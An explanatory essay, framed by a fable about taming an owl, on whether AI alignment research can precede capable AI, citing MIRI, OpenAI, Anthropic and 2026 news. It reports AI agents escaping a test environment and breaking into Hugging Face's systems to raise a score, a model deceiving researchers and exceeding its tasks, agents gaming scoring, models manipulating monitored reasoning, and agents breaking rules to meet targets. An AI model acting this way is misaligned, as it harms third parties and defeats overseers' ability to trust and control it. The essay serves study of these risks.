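In the 2014 exchange on LessWrong, John_Maxwell doubted that research without a young owl would yield much. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, disagreed. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of making superintelligence safe. In KatjaGrace's reading group, he offered two more examples besides quantum computing and Turing. The computer scientist Butler Lampson began studying covert channels, hidden routes by which a program can leak information, decades before attackers used them. NASA analyzes a Mars rover extensively before launch because it can't test the rover on Mars.

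In most of these cases, researchers already knew a lot about the thing they didn't yet have. Physicists had a well-tested theory of quantum mechanics before they had quantum computers, and Turing had defined his machines mathematically, so he could prove what they would do. In 2014 nobody could describe future AI systems that precisely, and researchers still can't describe the systems they have that precisely. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, writes that his field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a system applies its training to new situations. He thinks the field is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. In the fable's terms, the sparrows may need an owl to help with the research, and not only to practise on, as John_Maxwell wanted.

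MIRI tested Muehlhauser's side of the argument for a long time. Its researchers studied how an ideal reasoner should behave, whatever its design, and made some progress. In 2015 Nate Soares and three co-authors set out the conditions under which an AI would accept shutdown without resisting or seeking it, and showed that several natural proposals fall short. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, although it is far too slow for practical use. Neither result is a method for training a language model.

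MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) says that after two decades of technical study, the field is "nowhere near" being able to give a superintelligence a deep and lasting care for worthwhile goals. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon, and they want governments to halt development. Muehlhauser's examples look too hopeful in hindsight. But MIRI was a small institute that had to guess what future machines would be like, so its work tested theory under unfavorable conditions.

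### Were any owls born tamed?

gallabytes's hope for an AI "born tamed" rests on people making it from scratch, but they design less of it than that suggests. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed", and MIRI describes it in nearly the same words. Developers write a training procedure and repeat one simple step an enormous number of times. The result is a network whose workings they only partly understand.

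For most language models, too, training in how to behave comes late. Developers first train a base model to predict text, which gives it most of its abilities. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) notes that the base version of GPT-4 does not readily follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and the training reinforces the ones they rate highly.

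Developers follow Pastus's order fairly closely when they make a single chatbot, building its abilities first and shaping its conduct afterwards. This is safer than his plan in one way, because a base model does nothing until somebody runs it, while an owlet keeps growing.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tried to move some of the taming into the first stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and varied how much of the training text described AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaviour raised them. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

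This is the closest example so far of gallabytes's owl, but the models were small, and Pachocki doubts that such methods can withstand enough further training. He writes that if developers then push a model to achieve very hard objectives, it can learn to adapt its aligned-seeming thoughts to suit the goal.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They then tested whether a forecaster could predict, from the data and some facts about the model, which failures would increase. They kept the five most capable models for the final test, to imitate the problem of forecasting for a new and stronger AI.

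Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did about as well as chance when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. Models that had to predict their own behaviour did worse than chance. In the best method, an AI system read the data and rated how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour, and a simple statistical formula combined the ratings with past failure rates. This method was right 69.7% of the time on a test where half the cases were failures.

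Some taming before hatching is therefore possible. But Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and when they used their method to clean up real training data, the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear. The system that read the data was also GPT-5, so the method relied on an existing AI to check the training data for another.

### Experiments on young owls

John_Maxwell's approach has given engineers more to work with. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know how people could supervise an AI much more intelligent than themselves. No such AI existed, so they put a small model in the place of the people and a large one in the place of the AI. The experiment had four steps:

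1. They fine-tuned a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers.
2. They had this weak teacher answer new questions, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4, the strong student, on the teacher's answers.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4 separately on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (GPT-4 with correct answers − teacher)

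Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and GPT-4 with correct answers 90%. The student has recovered half of the gap.

The student did better than its teacher rather than simply copying its mistakes, and on language tasks it typically recovered about half of the gap. When the researchers changed the training to favour confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. The results were much worse on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to real alignment work. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

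Nobody could have run this experiment in 2014, because it depends on a student model that already knows more than its teacher can teach. Burns and colleagues point out, though, that any pair of weak and strong models will do, and in 2026 Anthropic used two small ones, with half a billion and 4 billion parameters. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents then worked on it for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

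The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder, which also reported that the gains vanished in production. AI can evidently help with research on taming AI, but people still have to check its work. Anthropic's researchers found that the agents had sometimes cheated on the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated. They think the hard part of such research is shifting from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't game.

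### Does taming carry over to a stronger owl?

The fable has one owl, while AI companies have released a long series of models, most stronger than the last. They can learn from each model before they build the next, which Pastus's flock could not do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this learning only recently became worthwhile. He says that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models an almost endless gold mine, and thinks that studying them for one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

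Amodei's argument partly follows Pastus's logic, since he wants to make time for taming now that there is something worth taming. It also suits his company, which sells frontier models. He probably underrates the bacteria, because Burns and colleagues published their results in December 2023.

Pachocki makes a similar case with better examples, writing that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. RLHF was key to the first AI assistants, and reasoning models made it possible to monitor a "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI avoids training on this text directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Researchers could hardly have developed this kind of monitoring before such models existed.

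But Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on this method, which arrived with one generation of models and is already weakening with the next. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which the company does have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing out their reasoning.

Soares, now MIRI's president, expects something more abrupt. In what he calls the "sharp left turn", an AI's abilities suddenly begin to generalise very widely, but its alignment doesn't generalise nearly as well, and many of the safeguards that seemed to work stop working. As with the treacherous turn, good results on weaker systems would have misled the AI's makers. MIRI concludes that people will have to solve many of the problems "on the first critical try", since those problems don't naturally appear in systems too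 weak to be dangerous.

This is the best reply to Amodei and Pachocki because its only objection is that experiments on today's models, though they teach people a great deal, don't teach enough. Some of the theory would have to be right before anyone could test it, as with NASA's rover. The argument's weakness is that nobody can check it on existing systems either, and MIRI's own record gives little reason to expect that theory in time.

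Evidence from current models points both ways. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether AI agents break rules to meet performance targets. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the larger model behaved unsafely in 12.5% of the cases where the smaller one had been safe. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and the reverse happened in only 1.2% of cases. These models are far too weak to settle what a superintelligence would do, but the results don't support the view that an AI becomes easier or harder to tame simply because it is larger.

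### What have the companies held back?

Pachocki supplies the strongest evidence that AI has followed Pastus's order. In September 2026 he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying more bluntly that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Both men work for companies trying to build much more capable AI, so they have an incentive to sound confident about controlling it.

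They were writing after a serious failure in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents, no worse aligned than these, could have caused catastrophic damage.

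Companies have also held back models over alignment concerns, a step Pastus's flock never considers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the breach forced the company to pause its own training. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites *The Wall Street Journal* as reporting that the company did so because the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. *The New York Times* also reported that the model had failed to meet safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

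Pachocki had described GPT-6 Astra, released that same month, as significantly better aligned than an earlier model, so progress in aligning one model did not carry over reliably to the next. Cancelling a release is also compatible with Pastus's plan, because OpenAI had already built the model and discovered while trying to align it that it was not fit for use. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

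Anthropic's delay is closer to what Scronkfinkle wanted, because it came before the model existed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company decided its next models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. It therefore put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says no incident prompted the delay.

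Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve future models' capabilities. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

Six weeks is a short time to work on a problem that has occupied MIRI for two decades. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but that reason concerns how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, not how much alignment research can be done in six weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted predictable, industry-wide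 pacing that outsiders could verify, and thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

Others doubted that Anthropic meant to slow down at all. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The delay is weak evidence against that view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop only if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

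### Sceptics and rivals

People who think the danger is remote are not following Pastus, even if they also want to build AI quickly, and neither are researchers who think alignment is nearly solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* rejects the researchers' view but explains their optimism: in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI would ever understand human values, and today's language models have made that worry look dated. MIRI answers that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values, but Pastus's reply doesn't depend on which side is right.

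Pachocki and Amodei agree with Pastus that taming is hard, and they keep building AI anyway. They differ from Pastus in that their companies work on taming AI while building it, and both men now want development of more powerful AI to slow down. Pastus also never gives their main reason for continuing. He leads the only flock in the story, so he could wait a year for Scronkfinkle to make progress and lose only a year of help with the nests.

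AI companies do have rivals. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, yet still gain by speeding up no matter what the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but adds that greatly accelerating such research may not be the right collective choice. Governments reason in the same way. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

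Persuading Pastus would have been enough to stop his flock, so the fable doesn't help here. Persuading Pachocki has not stopped OpenAI, and stopping OpenAI would not stop other developers. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, therefore addresses its advice to all developers at once. Axios' *First look* reports that the group proposes a slowdown agreement between the United States and China that each can verify, with companies in several countries building up slowly and superintelligence arriving around 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing, "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".
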